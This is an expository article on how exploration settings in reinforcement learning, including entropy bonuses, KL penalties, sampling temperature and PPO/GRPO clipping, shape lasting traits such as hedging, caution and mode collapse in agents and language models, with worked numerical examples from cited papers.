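# How entropy bonuses and exploration settings shape an agent's lasting behaviour

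## Exploration settings and what counts as a lasting disposition

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and collects numerical rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts it so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. An agent that only repeats what has worked so far never finds anything better, so engineers make it explore. They add a share of random actions, reward unpredictability, raise the temperature at which a language model picks its words, or penalise the agent for drifting away from an earlier, more varied model. Engineers can turn these settings off after training, but what the agent learned under them is harder to remove. Researchers have used proofs, toy simulations, robots and language models to study how much of a finished agent's caution, indecision or overconfidence comes from that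 learning.

### The agent and its policy

*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) describes the standard set-up. At each time step the agent receives a state, which describes its situation, and selects an action. It then receives a reward, which is a single number, and the next state. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment onward, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ. If γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps ahead counts for 7.29. The policy, π, is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. It is usually a probability distribution over actions, such as "in this state, left with probability 0.7 and right with 0.3". The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

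Language models fit this scheme easily. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, the action as the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy as the model itself. The environment adds no randomness, because the next state is just the old text plus the new token. So when a model gives two different answers to the same prompt, the difference comes entirely from the policy.

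Some algorithms, Q-learning among them, estimate how much return each action leads to and then take the action with the highest estimate. Policy gradient methods skip that detour and adjust the policy's own parameters θ, in the direction

average of [ ∇θ log πθ(a|s) · A ]

where A, the advantage, measures how much better things went after action a than they usually go from state s. If the usual return is 5 and this time it was 8, the advantage is +3 and the update makes the action more probable. A return of 4 makes it less probable.

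The formula averages only over actions that the agent took. An action with probability 0.001 comes up about once in a thousand visits, and until it does, its reward is not included in the average. Meanwhile, the actions that do come up gain probability at its expense, so the agent needs to explore. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, point out that Q-learning handles exploration separately from the policy it learns, whereas a policy gradient method explores through the randomness of the policy it is optimising. Policy gradients dominate the training of language models, so the policy that explores during training is usually also the one that training produces.

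### Entropy in numbers

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability:

H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

with the sum running over the actions. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A policy that splits two actions 0.5/0.5 has an entropy of 0.69 nats, which is the most that two actions allow. At 0.9/0.1 the figure is 0.33, at 0.99/0.01 it is 0.06, and a policy that always picks the same action has zero. Four equally likely actions give 1.39. For a language model, researchers usually compute the entropy at each token and average over the response.

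High entropy and wide exploration are different things, though people often conflate them. Taricco (2026) notes in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a policy can be random at every step and still stay trapped in a small region of the state space. An agent can also reach many states using a set of consistent, nearly deterministic skills.

### The settings

The simplest exploration method is ε-greedy action choice, in which the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the one it rates best. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε for their Q-learning agents from 1 to a final value of 0.1, 0.01 or 0.5 over the first four million frames, so some copies of the agent still acted at random half the time after the schedule ended.

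An entropy bonus works on the training objective and leaves the drawing of actions alone. In its fullest form the agent maximises

expected sum of [ r(s, a) + α H(π(·|s)) ]

where r is the reward and α, the entropy coefficient, fixes how much reward a nat of entropy is worth. The size of α means little apart from the size of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving α, and Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, found their method particularly sensitive to this scale. With small rewards the policy became nearly uniform and failed to exploit what it had found. With large ones it learned fast, turned nearly deterministic, and got stuck in poor solutions.

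Entropy bonuses go back to Williams and Peng (1991), who built an entropy-maximising variant of REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, in *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They found that it did especially well on hierarchically organised tasks. In 2016, Mnih and colleagues used an entropy bonus in A3C, an algorithm in which many copies of an agent learn in parallel. They gave it a weight of 0.01 on Atari games and 0.0001 on simulated physical control, and said it was meant to discourage premature convergence on suboptimal deterministic policies. Soft actor-critic then made entropy central to the objective, so that the agent's task was to succeed while acting as randomly as possible. A follow-up, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), added a rule that adjusts α, the entropy weight, during training to hold entropy near a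 target. The role of entropy bonuses in language models is less settled, as Yang and colleagues report strong results both with and without explicit ones.

Sampling temperature is the setting that users of chatbots may have met. A language model produces a score z for every token, and the program that draws the next token uses the probabilities

π(token) = exp(z/τ) / Σ exp(z′/τ)

with τ as the sampling temperature and the sum running over the whole vocabulary. Suppose two tokens stand at 0.9 and 0.1 when τ = 1. At τ = 2 they stand at 0.75 and 0.25, at τ = 0.5 at about 0.99 and 0.01, and as τ approaches zero the model always picks the top token.

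"Higher temperature" in a paper may refer to either the entropy coefficient α or the sampling temperature τ. Haarnoja and colleagues call α the "temperature", and Taricco confirms that this usage is common. The name comes from the formula for the best policy, where α divides action values much as τ divides scores. But changing τ after training alters how tokens are drawn without changing the model's weights, while α acts only through training and has no meaning once training stops. The symbols vary too, as Mnih and colleagues write β for the entropy coefficient and Ahmed and colleagues write τ. It is safest to call α the entropy coefficient and to keep "sampling temperature" for τ.

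A KL penalty charges the policy for differing from a reference model, usually the model from which training started. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

KL = Σ π(a|s) log [ π(a|s) / πref(a|s) ]

and training subtracts β times this amount from the objective. If the reference is perfectly even, the penalty amounts to an entropy bonus, because KL then equals a constant minus the entropy. A language model is far from even, so the penalty protects whatever variety the reference had and no more. If the reference puts 0.99 on one token, the penalty pulls towards 0.99. The gradient in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) makes the pull concrete. It adds β(πref/π − 1) to the advantage of each token. A token that has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1 gets an upward push of β, and one that has risen from 0.1 to 0.2 gets a downward push of half that.

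### PPO, GRPO and the clipping limits

The remaining setting, clipping, came into use to keep training stable and turned out to affect exploration as well. It comes from proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed so that an agent could make several updates from one batch of experience without wrecking itself. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. PPO maximises the average of

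min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) · A )

with ε typically 0.2 (no relation to the ε of random actions). For an action that turned out well, the objective stops rewarding further increases once ρ passes 1.2. For one that turned out badly, it stops rewarding further decreases below 0.8. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no restraint at all. Those runs used no entropy bonus, though the paper's general objective has a slot for one. The restraint is also softer than it looks. As *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) puts it, clipping limits the incentive to move the ratio and leaves the ratio itself free to move.

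Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, adapts PPO to language models. PPO normally trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt, scores them, and uses the group's average score as the baseline. If two of eight answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25, so the right answers get an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation. When all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, which is one reason variety among the samples matters so much here. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives an objective with both the clipped term and a β-weighted KL penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes putting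 that penalty directly in the loss as standard for GRPO, whereas PPO-style training would subtract it from the reward.

The procedure is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when a program can check the answer, for example by comparing it with a known solution in mathematics or running unit tests on code. Most recent work on exploration in language models uses RLVR, largely because it is prone to entropy collapse, a rapid fall of the policy's entropy to near zero.

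Clipping matters here because it limits changes in proportion to an action's probability. With ε = 0.2, the incentive to raise that probability ends at 0.6 if it starts at 0.5, but at 0.012 if it starts at 0.01. A rare token that led to a correct answer can therefore gain very little per round. Some training recipes now use separate lower and upper limits and set the upper one higher. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also varies the lower limit, from the usual 0.2 to 0.28 and to 0.12, and tries removing clipping. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) proved that, under stated conditions, clipping at the lower limit raises entropy and clipping at the upper limit lowers it. By their analysis, a larger ε at the upper limit slows collapse, so Taricco's summary that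 a larger ε allows faster collapse is right only for the lower limit.

### Three routes to a lasting trace

Here, a disposition is a pattern in an agent's behaviour that remains after training ends and exploration is off. An exploration setting could produce one in at least three ways.

An entropy bonus could change which policy is optimal. For example, an agent might have to enter one of two rooms. The first has a single action, with a reward of 1, and the second has four, each with a reward of 0.5. With an entropy bonus of α = 0.5, the second room's value rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × ln 4, or about 1.19, while the first room's stays at 1. The best policy then favours the room with the lower reward. Making the agent always take its most probable choice afterwards doesn't fix this, because that choice is now the second room. Haarnoja and colleagues describe the same mechanism as an advantage for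 exploration, because including entropy in the value function raises the value of regions where the agent can behave randomly.

Much of an entropy bonus's effect depends on how it is implemented. In A3C, the return contains only rewards, and the entropy term acts separately on each state the agent visits. This version makes the action probabilities within a state more even but gives the agent no credit for heading towards states with more options. Two papers can both report "an entropy bonus" and differ on whether the agent gets that credit. A KL penalty also moves the optimum towards the reference model.

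An exploration setting can also change the experience an agent learns from without changing its objective. Ahmed and colleagues observe that any change in the policy changes which states the agent visits, and therefore the data for the next update. An agent that takes one step in ten at random will sometimes fall off a ledge it walks beside. Whether those falls teach it to keep away from the edge depends on the algorithm. Q-learning computes the value of a state as if the best action would follow, while Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, uses the action that actually followed, even if it was random.

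The last possibility is an early habit that later training does not undo. In an experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, an agent starts in a corner of a five-by-five grid, with a good reward in one direction and a lesser one in another. They computed the policy gradient exactly, so sampling luck played no part, but about a quarter of the randomly initialized policies still ended up going to the lesser reward. When they added an entropy bonus and let it decay during training, none did. The bonus had faded by the end of training, but its effect on which corner the agents went to remained. This was an intervention that changed only the entropy bonus, though the lasting trait it produced was simply a better route. The experiment did not test temperament, and results from a 25-square grid may not carry over to language models.

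In practice, an entropy bonus that changes the agent's training target also changes the experience it learns from. Both changes can lead to lasting habits, so telling their effects apart takes further tests.

### What would show persistence

A test for a lasting disposition should at least evaluate the mode of the policy, meaning the policy that always takes its most probable action. Ahmed and colleagues do the equivalent for simulated walking robots by setting the spread of the action distribution to zero. Haarnoja and colleagues use the mean action, which generally earned more reward than sampling did on a four-legged robot task. The gap between the two scores is the reward lost to randomness still present at test time, and changing one line of the evaluation code removes it. A trait that remains in the mode is more likely to have been learned. However, Haarnoja and colleagues note in a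 figure caption that the mean action is not, in general, the best action for reward alone, because training also maximised entropy.

Greedy decoding is a slightly imperfect test of a language model's lasting disposition, because taking the most probable token at every step does not always yield the most probable answer. Suppose a model opens with "A" with probability 0.6 and then splits evenly between two continuations, so each of those answers has probability 0.3. It opens with "B" with probability 0.4 and has only one continuation, so that answer has probability 0.4. Greedy decoding still returns an "A" answer, even though the "B" answer is more probable.

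A stronger test is to set the entropy coefficient or KL weight to zero and keep training on the same task. If the trait fades, the altered objective was maintaining it. If the trait survives a long stretch of ordinary training, it is more likely a habit formed early on, at least when it lowers reward and training would therefore tend to remove it. Moving the agent to new tasks shows whether it learned to be cautious or only learned one cautious path through one maze. Training it further on a different reward shows how easily the trait can be changed. Few experiments include all of these tests.

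These tests can show that a setting caused a trait only when the agent is compared with one trained the same way except for that setting. Both kinds of agent also need several training runs. When Haarnoja and colleagues trained a deterministic variant of their agent five times on a simulated humanoid, the results varied so widely between random seeds that the difference found by comparing one run of each kind would have depended heavily on the seeds used. Measurements on a released model can show that a trait exists but not which setting caused it, because its makers set many things at once.

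### Measuring the traits

Hedging means keeping probability on several options whose rewards differ. The rewards must differ because a policy that splits evenly between two equally good actions loses nothing, and soft actor-critic's objective favours that split. If the options pay 1 and 0.8 and the policy plays them 0.6/0.4, it earns 0.92 on average, and the missing 0.08 is a fair measure of the hedge. The policy's mode leaves out the hedge because it puts everything on one option, so measuring it requires reading the probabilities directly, at τ = 1, from an agent whose entropy bonus has been removed. The spread is then a real property of the trained weights, though it affects behaviour only if someone samples from the policy, as users of language models commonly do. Verbal hedging, such as writing "perhaps" or "it may be", is a separate matter, because a model can produce those words with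 near certainty at every token.

Dithering is switching between actions or lines of thought without following one through. In a grid or a game, researchers can count reversals or compare the agent's path with the shortest one. In a language model's reasoning, they can count the approaches it drops before reaching a result. Random actions produce reversals on their own, so researchers should measure dithering while the agent always takes its most probable action, the mode of its policy. This makes the policy deterministic, and if the environment is deterministic too, an agent that returns to an earlier state will repeat the same loop forever unless the state includes some record of the past.

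The clearest way to measure risk-taking is to offer the agent a choice between a gamble and a sure amount. If the gamble has even odds of paying 10 or nothing, it averages 5, so an agent that switches to the sure amount once that amount reaches 4 is giving up 1 on average to avoid the risk. Robot experiments more often record how far the agent stays from a hazard, which is harder to interpret. An agent that still acts at random some of the time is right to keep its distance, because a random move could take it into the hazard. The distance counts as a disposition only if the agent still keeps it after it stops acting at random.

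Measuring overconfidence requires comparing the probabilities a model assigns to its answers with how often those answers are correct. If a model assigns 90% probability to each of a set of answers and 70% of them are correct, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Low entropy alone doesn't establish overconfidence, because a model that assigns 99% to each of its answers and is right 99 times in 100 is well calibrated. Taricco makes the same point about tokens, where low entropy may mean confident reasoning, premature collapse or overfitting.

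Narrowness is easy to confuse with overconfidence, but it has its own measure, pass@k, which is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves the first and never the second. Both score 50% at pass@1, but at pass@2 the first model scores 75% and the second still scores 50%.

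## Theory: what an entropy bonus makes optimal

An entropy bonus changes which policy is best, and a few lines of algebra give the new best policy exactly. The algebra describes only the policy that training would settle on if everything went well, so longer or more careful training would not remove a flaw in that policy.

### The softmax policy and the soft value

Start with a single state, and let Q(a) be the return that the agent can expect after action a. Without a bonus, the agent does best by always taking the action with the highest Q. With a bonus of weight α, it maximises

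Σ π(a) Q(a) − α Σ π(a) log π(a)

over all ways of sharing out the probability. At the maximum, shifting a sliver of probability from one action to another gains nothing, which requires Q(a) − α log π(a) to be the same number for every action. Call that number V. Solving for π gives

π(a) = exp(Q(a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(b)/α)

with the sum running over all the actions b. This is called the softmax policy, and it has the same form as the formula for sampling from a language model. The probabilities have to add up to 1, and that fixes V:

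V = α log Σ exp(Q(b)/α)

Researchers call V the soft value of the state. It is the most the agent can score from that state under the new objective, which is the average return plus α times the entropy.

In a task with several steps, Q includes the soft value of the next state, s′: Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γV(s′). An action is therefore worth more if it leads to states where the agent can act at random, which explains most of the odd behaviour in this theory.

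Suppose two actions give rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. The optimal choice probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards divided by α. At α = 0.1 that ratio is 1, so the odds favour the better action by e to 1, and the agent chooses it about 73% of the time. Its average reward is 0.973, which is 0.027 below the maximum, but its policy has 0.58 nats of entropy, which adds 0.058 to the objective. At α = 0.01 the odds are e¹⁰ to 1, or about 22,000 to 1, so the agent almost always chooses the better action.

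The reward lost to hedging falls much faster than α does. An older bound limits this loss to α times the KL divergence between the best policy and the reference. Here that is α ln 2, or 0.069 at α = 0.1 and 0.0069 at α = 0.01. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves that in problems with finitely many states and actions, the loss shrinks exponentially in 1/α. In the two-action example, cutting α tenfold reduces the loss nearly 6,000-fold, from 0.027 to about 0.0000045.

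Always taking the policy's most likely action (its mode) removes this kind of hedge. In *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Eysenbach and Levine (2019) find it troubling that many papers report training a random policy with an entropy bonus and then testing the deterministic version. (MaxEnt, short for maximum entropy, is the usual name for training with the full bonus.) They looked for problems in which hedging is the right answer.

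One of them involves a cookie in one of two jars. Suppose the agent believes with probability 0.8 that the cookie is in the left jar, and follows the same fixed policy on every try until it finds the cookie. Always looking left takes one try if the belief is right and goes on forever if it is wrong. The average number of tries is 0.8/π(left) + 0.2/π(right), and the policy that minimises it is proportional to the square root of the belief, so the agent looks left two times in three and needs 1.8 tries on average. An agent trained with α = 1 and a reward of ½ log(belief) learns exactly this policy. But the argument assumes that the agent doesn't remember which jars it has found empty. An agent that did would need only 1.2 tries on average, with no randomness. Switching off sampling also removes any benefit of the random policy, because the agent then always takes its most probable action, which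 is to look left.

### Places with many options

A different preference can survive in the mode. If a state has n equally good actions, each with return q, its soft value is

V = α log( n · exp(q/α) ) = q + α ln n

whereas a state with one such action is worth just q. This is why the room with four rewards of 0.5 beat the room with a single reward of 1 in the earlier example, where α was 0.5. At the door, the softmax policy chooses the poorer room about 60% of the time, and its mode does so every time. The preference flips once α exceeds 0.5/ln 4, or about 0.36.

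If the environment has no randomness and there is no discounting, the softmax policy follows each complete route with probability proportional to exp(return/α). The good room has one route, with weight e² ≈ 7.4. The poor room has four, each with weight e ≈ 2.7, which together weigh 10.9. The most probable single route is the good one, at 40% against 15% for each of the others. An agent that takes the most probable action at each step never follows it, because the agent has to pick a door first, and the four poor routes share a door, which makes that door more probable. Greedy decoding can miss a language model's most probable answer for the same reason.

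The bonus also accumulates over time. An agent that stays where it always has n good options collects α ln n at every step, which adds up to a discounted total of α ln n/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, having four options instead of one adds 0.014 per step and 1.39 in total discounted return, so a small entropy coefficient can still have a large effect when the task is long.

What counts as an option here is an action, whatever it does. Three buttons that open the same door count as three. A KL penalty works a little differently, because it weights each action by its probability under the reference model:

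V = β log Σ πref(a) exp(Q(a)/β)

Under the penalty, a state's value depends on how much probability the reference puts on good actions, rather than on how many good actions there are. A state with four actions, all good, is worth no more than a state whose only action is good. If the reference puts only a tenth of its probability on good actions, the state's value falls by up to β ln 10. The penalty and the bonus agree when the reference spreads its probability evenly and every state has the same set of actions.

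An entropy bonus can make an agent look cautious. Some moves beside a cliff are fatal, and Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) point out in *Viability of Future Actions* that the entropy of a policy that never falls is at most the logarithm of the number of safe moves. The bonus therefore gives the agent a reason to stay where more moves are safe. Massiani and colleagues proved that, when falling is forbidden, the best policy approaches the one that maximises entropy alone as α grows. They argue informally that the policy's most likely actions keep the agent away from hazards, and they support this with experiments on a grid and on simulated robots. The argument depends on falling being forbidden or heavily penalised. If the agent only receives a fixed penalty for falling and can go on acting afterwards, a large enough α makes the bonus outweigh the penalty, and the agent becomes less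 safe.

In finite problems, lowering α to zero towards the end of training removes any of these preferences that reduces reward, provided the agent keeps up with the optimal policy as it changes. It doesn't remove preferences between policies with equal reward. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) shows that, among those policies, the limit is the one closest to the reference policy, averaged over the states the agent visits. If the reference policy gives every action equal probability, the limit is the policy that is most random over the long run.

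The resulting preference can be strong. Suppose both branches of a fork give the same reward forever, but one leads to a state where two actions are good at every step and the other to a state where only one is. With γ = 0.9, the extra entropy is worth 9α ln 2 at the fork. Dividing by α leaves 9 ln 2, so as α approaches zero, the odds in favour of the first branch tend to 2⁹, or 512 to 1. When Jhaveri and colleagues ran soft Q-learning on a three-state problem and shrank the coefficient, the policy became nearly deterministic in one state, choosing one of two equally good actions because it allowed more variety later. Their fix is to estimate the values with a much smaller coefficient than the one used for acting, so that the limiting policy gives all the best actions in a state equal probability.

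### When the bonus picks the wrong state

These ties don't reduce the agent's reward, but *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) describes a small problem where an entropy bonus does. The agent starts by choosing a number between −1 and 1. A negative number takes it to a good state and any other number to a bad one. In the good state it chooses again, and earns +1 if its number is within 0.1 of zero and −20 otherwise. In the bad state every choice earns −1. The agent therefore does best by going to the good state and then choosing a number within 0.1 of zero.

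Because the actions form a continuous range, an integral replaces the sum in the soft value, and the width of the range of good actions replaces their number. That width is 0.2 in the good state and 2 in the bad one. Leaving out discounting, and the −20 term, which contributes almost nothing, the soft values are

good state: 1 + α ln 0.2

bad state: −1 + α ln 2

At α = 1 these come to −0.61 and −0.31, so the bad state has the higher value. The two values are equal when α ln 10 = 2, or α ≈ 0.87. Above that, the agent prefers the state where it is certain to lose. The paper's discount of 0.99 shrinks both values by the same factor (to −0.603 and −0.304 at α = 1, seen from the start), so it doesn't change the α at which they are equal.

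At α = 1, the exact softmax policy goes to the bad state about 57% of the time when its actions are sampled, and always goes there if the agent takes the policy's mode instead. Zhang and colleagues also trained agents on the problem. Soft actor-critic centred its choices in the middle of the wrong half, while PPO, run without an entropy bonus, found the right half. These agents differ in algorithm as well as bonus, so the comparison alone would be weak evidence that the bonus is responsible, but the algebra already isolates it as the cause.

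For a given α, the agent prefers the bad state if that state's reward is above 1 − α ln 10. At α = 0.1 the reward must exceed 0.77, so the agent gives up at most 0.23. The loss can grow when a task requires repeated precision. If the good route needed ten careful choices in a row, each with the same narrow window, and the bad route allowed ten free ones, the crossover α would fall from 0.87 to about 0.087. A vehicle or drone near the edge of stability is in roughly this situation, and Zhang and colleagues report that soft actor-critic failed in such tasks in simulation.

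Their general theorem shows that someone can plant such a trap in any task with continuous actions. They call the construction an entropic bifurcation extension, and it goes as follows. Choose a state s. Between s and each state that can follow it, insert a new one. At the inserted state, one range of actions carries the agent on to where it was going, and another range ends the episode. The designer is free to set the widths of the two ranges and the reward for ending, and these are enough to give the inserted state any soft value at all. To make the agent follow some chosen distribution π at s, the designer sets the values so that

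Q(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s)

Substituting this into the softmax formula gives exactly π and leaves the soft value of s unchanged, so nothing changes at other states. With a suitable reward for carrying on, the policy that earns the most reward also stays the same. If the designer does this at every state, the entropy-regularised optimum can earn as little as the worst policy in the original task, even though the true optimum earns as much as before.

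The error remains at convergence. Zhang and colleagues stress that it does not come from too little data or poor exploration. An agent that explored everything and learned every value perfectly would still make it. In this way, an exploration setting can cause an error in an agent's behaviour that lasts as long as the bonus stays in the objective.

The theorem shows that such traps are possible, but not how often they occur in natural tasks. It also assumes that α is fixed before the designer builds the trap, so for any α there is some task on which it fails. Müller and Cayci instead fix the problem and then shrink α, which makes the loss vanish, so every finite task has some α small enough to be harmless.

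### The bonus as insurance

There is also a mathematical case for the bonus. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) prove that the same objective protects an agent against certain changes in its rewards or environment. They measure this protection by how much reward the agent can still count on after an adversary sees its policy and picks the worst change from a limited set.

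The entropy-regularised score equals the agent's worst-case reward when the reward can change. The proof assumes α = 1, finite rewards, and a policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. The two-action example in both of their papers has rewards of 2 and 1, so at α = 1 the softmax policy again chooses the actions with probabilities of 73% and 27%.

The benefit of a random policy is easiest to see in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022), which measures randomness by the KL divergence from an even policy. In this version, the adversary can cut the reward of the action that the agent favours, within a budget that depends on α. Against the 73/27 policy, the worst allowed change lowers the first action's reward from 2 to 1.62 and raises the other's from 1 to 1.62, so the agent gets 1.62 whichever action it takes. If the agent always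 takes the first action, the adversary can lower its reward to 1.31. The 73/27 policy therefore raises the guaranteed reward by 0.31, but it earns 0.27 less when the adversary changes nothing (1.73 instead of 2).

The two groups disagree about whether the method is robust with respect to the reward it trains on. Eysenbach and Levine say that theirs is not. Brekelmans and colleagues attribute this to plain entropy, which adds a constant to the score. If the KL divergence is used instead, the protected set includes the training reward, and stronger regularisation enlarges the set. The best policy is the same in both versions, but the KL version is easier to interpret.

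The result for changes in the environment needs more assumptions. Rewards must be positive, the randomness of the environment must have finite entropy, and the agent must train on a different, more pessimistic reward:

r̄ = (1/T) log r + H(next state | state, action)

where T is the length of the episode. The logarithm makes low rewards hurt more, and the entropy term favours places where the environment is itself unpredictable. Under these conditions, the score of a policy on r̄ gives a lower bound on what it will earn on r in the worst environment from the allowed set. The bound has the form exp(score + log T), and nothing guarantees that it is tight.

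The allowed set contains environments whose transition probabilities are close enough to the original ones, on average along the agent's path. The adversary can make large changes in a few states or small ones in many, within a budget that is at least T times the policy's average entropy. In a worked example with one-dimensional states, the adversary increases the noise in each step and shifts the next state. A budget of 10 allows shifts of up to about 2.9, and a budget below 5.6 allows no change of this kind. An environment with a new wall that makes a once-possible move strictly impossible is outside the set, because its distance from the original is infinite.

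In practice the agents coped with some walls anyway. Eysenbach and Levine trained simulated robots to push a puck to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way. The agent trained without a bonus always took the same route and nearly always hit the obstacle, while the one trained with a bonus used many routes and often avoided it. In a peg-insertion task, both agents succeeded when the hole moved slightly, but only the agent trained with the bonus succeeded when the hole moved 1.5 or 2 cm in the worst direction. Eysenbach and Levine also pushed the puck aside in mid-episode and compared several values of α. Only the largest value protected against the bigger pushes.

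The robustness proofs concern the random policy, and the agent in the obstacle test was still sampling its actions. It was protected because it had many routes and used a different one each time. A finished agent that follows the mode has only one route, and the reward theorem excludes the mode because it gives most actions zero probability. This robustness is therefore not yet a disposition in the sense used here. The hazard avoidance that Massiani and colleagues describe is supposed to show in the mode, but it concerns staying safe, whereas Eysenbach and Levine ask about keeping up the reward.

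### How both results can be true

The two results judge the same softmax policy by different standards. Zhang and colleagues consider the return it gets on the rewards as written, while Eysenbach and Levine consider the return it is guaranteed if someone tampers with those rewards. Doing well by one standard can make a policy do badly by the other.

The toy problem shows this when we measure randomness as Brekelmans and colleagues do, by divergence from an even policy. At α = 1 the good state is worth 1 − ln 10, or −1.30, and the bad state is worth −1. In the good state the agent has to put nearly all its probability on a tenth of the actions, so an adversary can concentrate on those and lower their reward from +1 to −1.30. In the bad state the agent spreads its probability evenly, and the adversary's budget is too small to lower every reward at once. The agent is right to choose the bad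 state if the adversary is a real threat, but otherwise it gives up 2 units of reward.

So choosing α amounts to assuming how wrong the rewards might be, even if the engineer doesn't intend it. Most people who set α are thinking about exploration and have no particular view on adversaries. The environment theorem guarantees them even less, because it requires training on the logarithm of the reward, which they rarely do. It does not apply to the toy problem, where most of the rewards are negative and so have no real logarithm.

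### From the optimum to a trained network

These results describe exact optima, and a trained network may be some way from one. One reason is that it may be unable to represent the optimum. Soft actor-critic usually draws its actions from a bell curve, which must be very narrow to avoid the −20 in the toy problem. Zhang and colleagues calculated that this limitation widened the bad state's lead from 0.30 for the exact policy to 1.21 for the trained one.

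Small errors in the estimated values also matter more as α shrinks, because the softmax formula divides them by α. With the earlier rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, if a network overrates the second action by 0.2, the split at α = 0.1 changes from 73/27 to 27/73. At α = 0.01 the agent takes the worse action almost every time, even though the exact optimum at that setting almost always takes the better one. Jhaveri and colleagues find a version of this problem in their proofs. Outside finite problems, the values converge as the coefficient goes to zero, but the policies may not.

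The option-counting argument also applies only when the value includes future entropy, so it gives no reason to expect the same preference from A3C, or from methods that deliberately leave entropy out of the value estimate. It does not cover habits that form early in training and remain after α changes, because the optimum does not depend on how the agent reached it.

Perhaps the largest gap in the theory is that it doesn't predict how a trained network will behave on new tasks. The formulas define the best policy for each problem separately, based on that problem's rewards. A network shares its weights across situations, so a preference it learns in training may or may not carry over to new tasks. In either case, the network could match the optimum on the training task.

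## Theory: why reinforcement learning narrows a language model

Language models usually give less varied answers after reinforcement learning, even when engineers add a KL penalty to keep them close to a more varied reference model. The softmax algebra explains part of this narrowing. Researchers disagree about the rest, which depends on how training moves towards the optimum.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

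It is easiest to treat a whole answer y as one action with reward R(y). Training with a KL penalty of weight β then maximises

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / πref(y) ]

Expanding the logarithm turns the penalty into an entropy bonus of weight β plus an extra reward of β log πref(y) for each answer, a step that *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) sets out as a lemma. The softmax formula therefore still applies, with R(y) + β log πref(y) in place of Q:

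π*(y) = πref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of the numerators over all answers, and it cancels when we compare two of them:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [ πref(y₁) / πref(y₂) ] · exp( (R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β )

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, draw most of their conclusions from this ratio. ("Mode collapse" is the usual name for a model's probability piling up on one kind of answer.)

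Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model and earn rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. At β = 0.1, the better answer ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other, the same 73/27 split that an entropy bonus of that size produces. At β = 0.001, a common setting, the ratio is e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, so the model will practically never produce the slightly worse answer.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It argues that a KL penalty rules out mode collapse, because the optimal policy gives every answer some probability if the reference model does. The mathematics is right, but that probability could be 10⁻⁴³, so the result doesn't ensure that the model will produce varied answers in practice.

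Swapping the two distributions inside the KL divergence gives forward KL, which leads to a milder formula. An answer's probability is then βπref(y)/(Λ − R(y)), with Λ chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. For the same two answers, the ratio of their probabilities is about 2.4 at β = 0.1 and 200 at β = 0.001. GX-Chen and colleagues show that forward KL doesn't guarantee variety, despite its reputation for preserving it.

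### Equal rewards keep the old habits

In RLVR, every right answer usually earns a reward of 1 and every wrong answer earns 0. Suppose the task is to name a prime number between 12 and 18. The reference model answers 13 with probability 0.45 and 17 with probability 0.05, and spreads the other 0.5 evenly over fifty wrong answers. The two right answers earn equal rewards, so the exponential factor is 1 and the optimum keeps their original 9:1 ratio for any β.

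β controls accuracy. At β = 1, the optimum gives 13 about 66% of the time, 17 about 7%, and a wrong answer the remaining 27%. At β = 0.1, wrong answers almost vanish, and 13 and 17 split 90% to 10%. Loosening the penalty further doesn't change this split, because the preference for 13 came from the reference model's training text and reinforcement learning preserves it.

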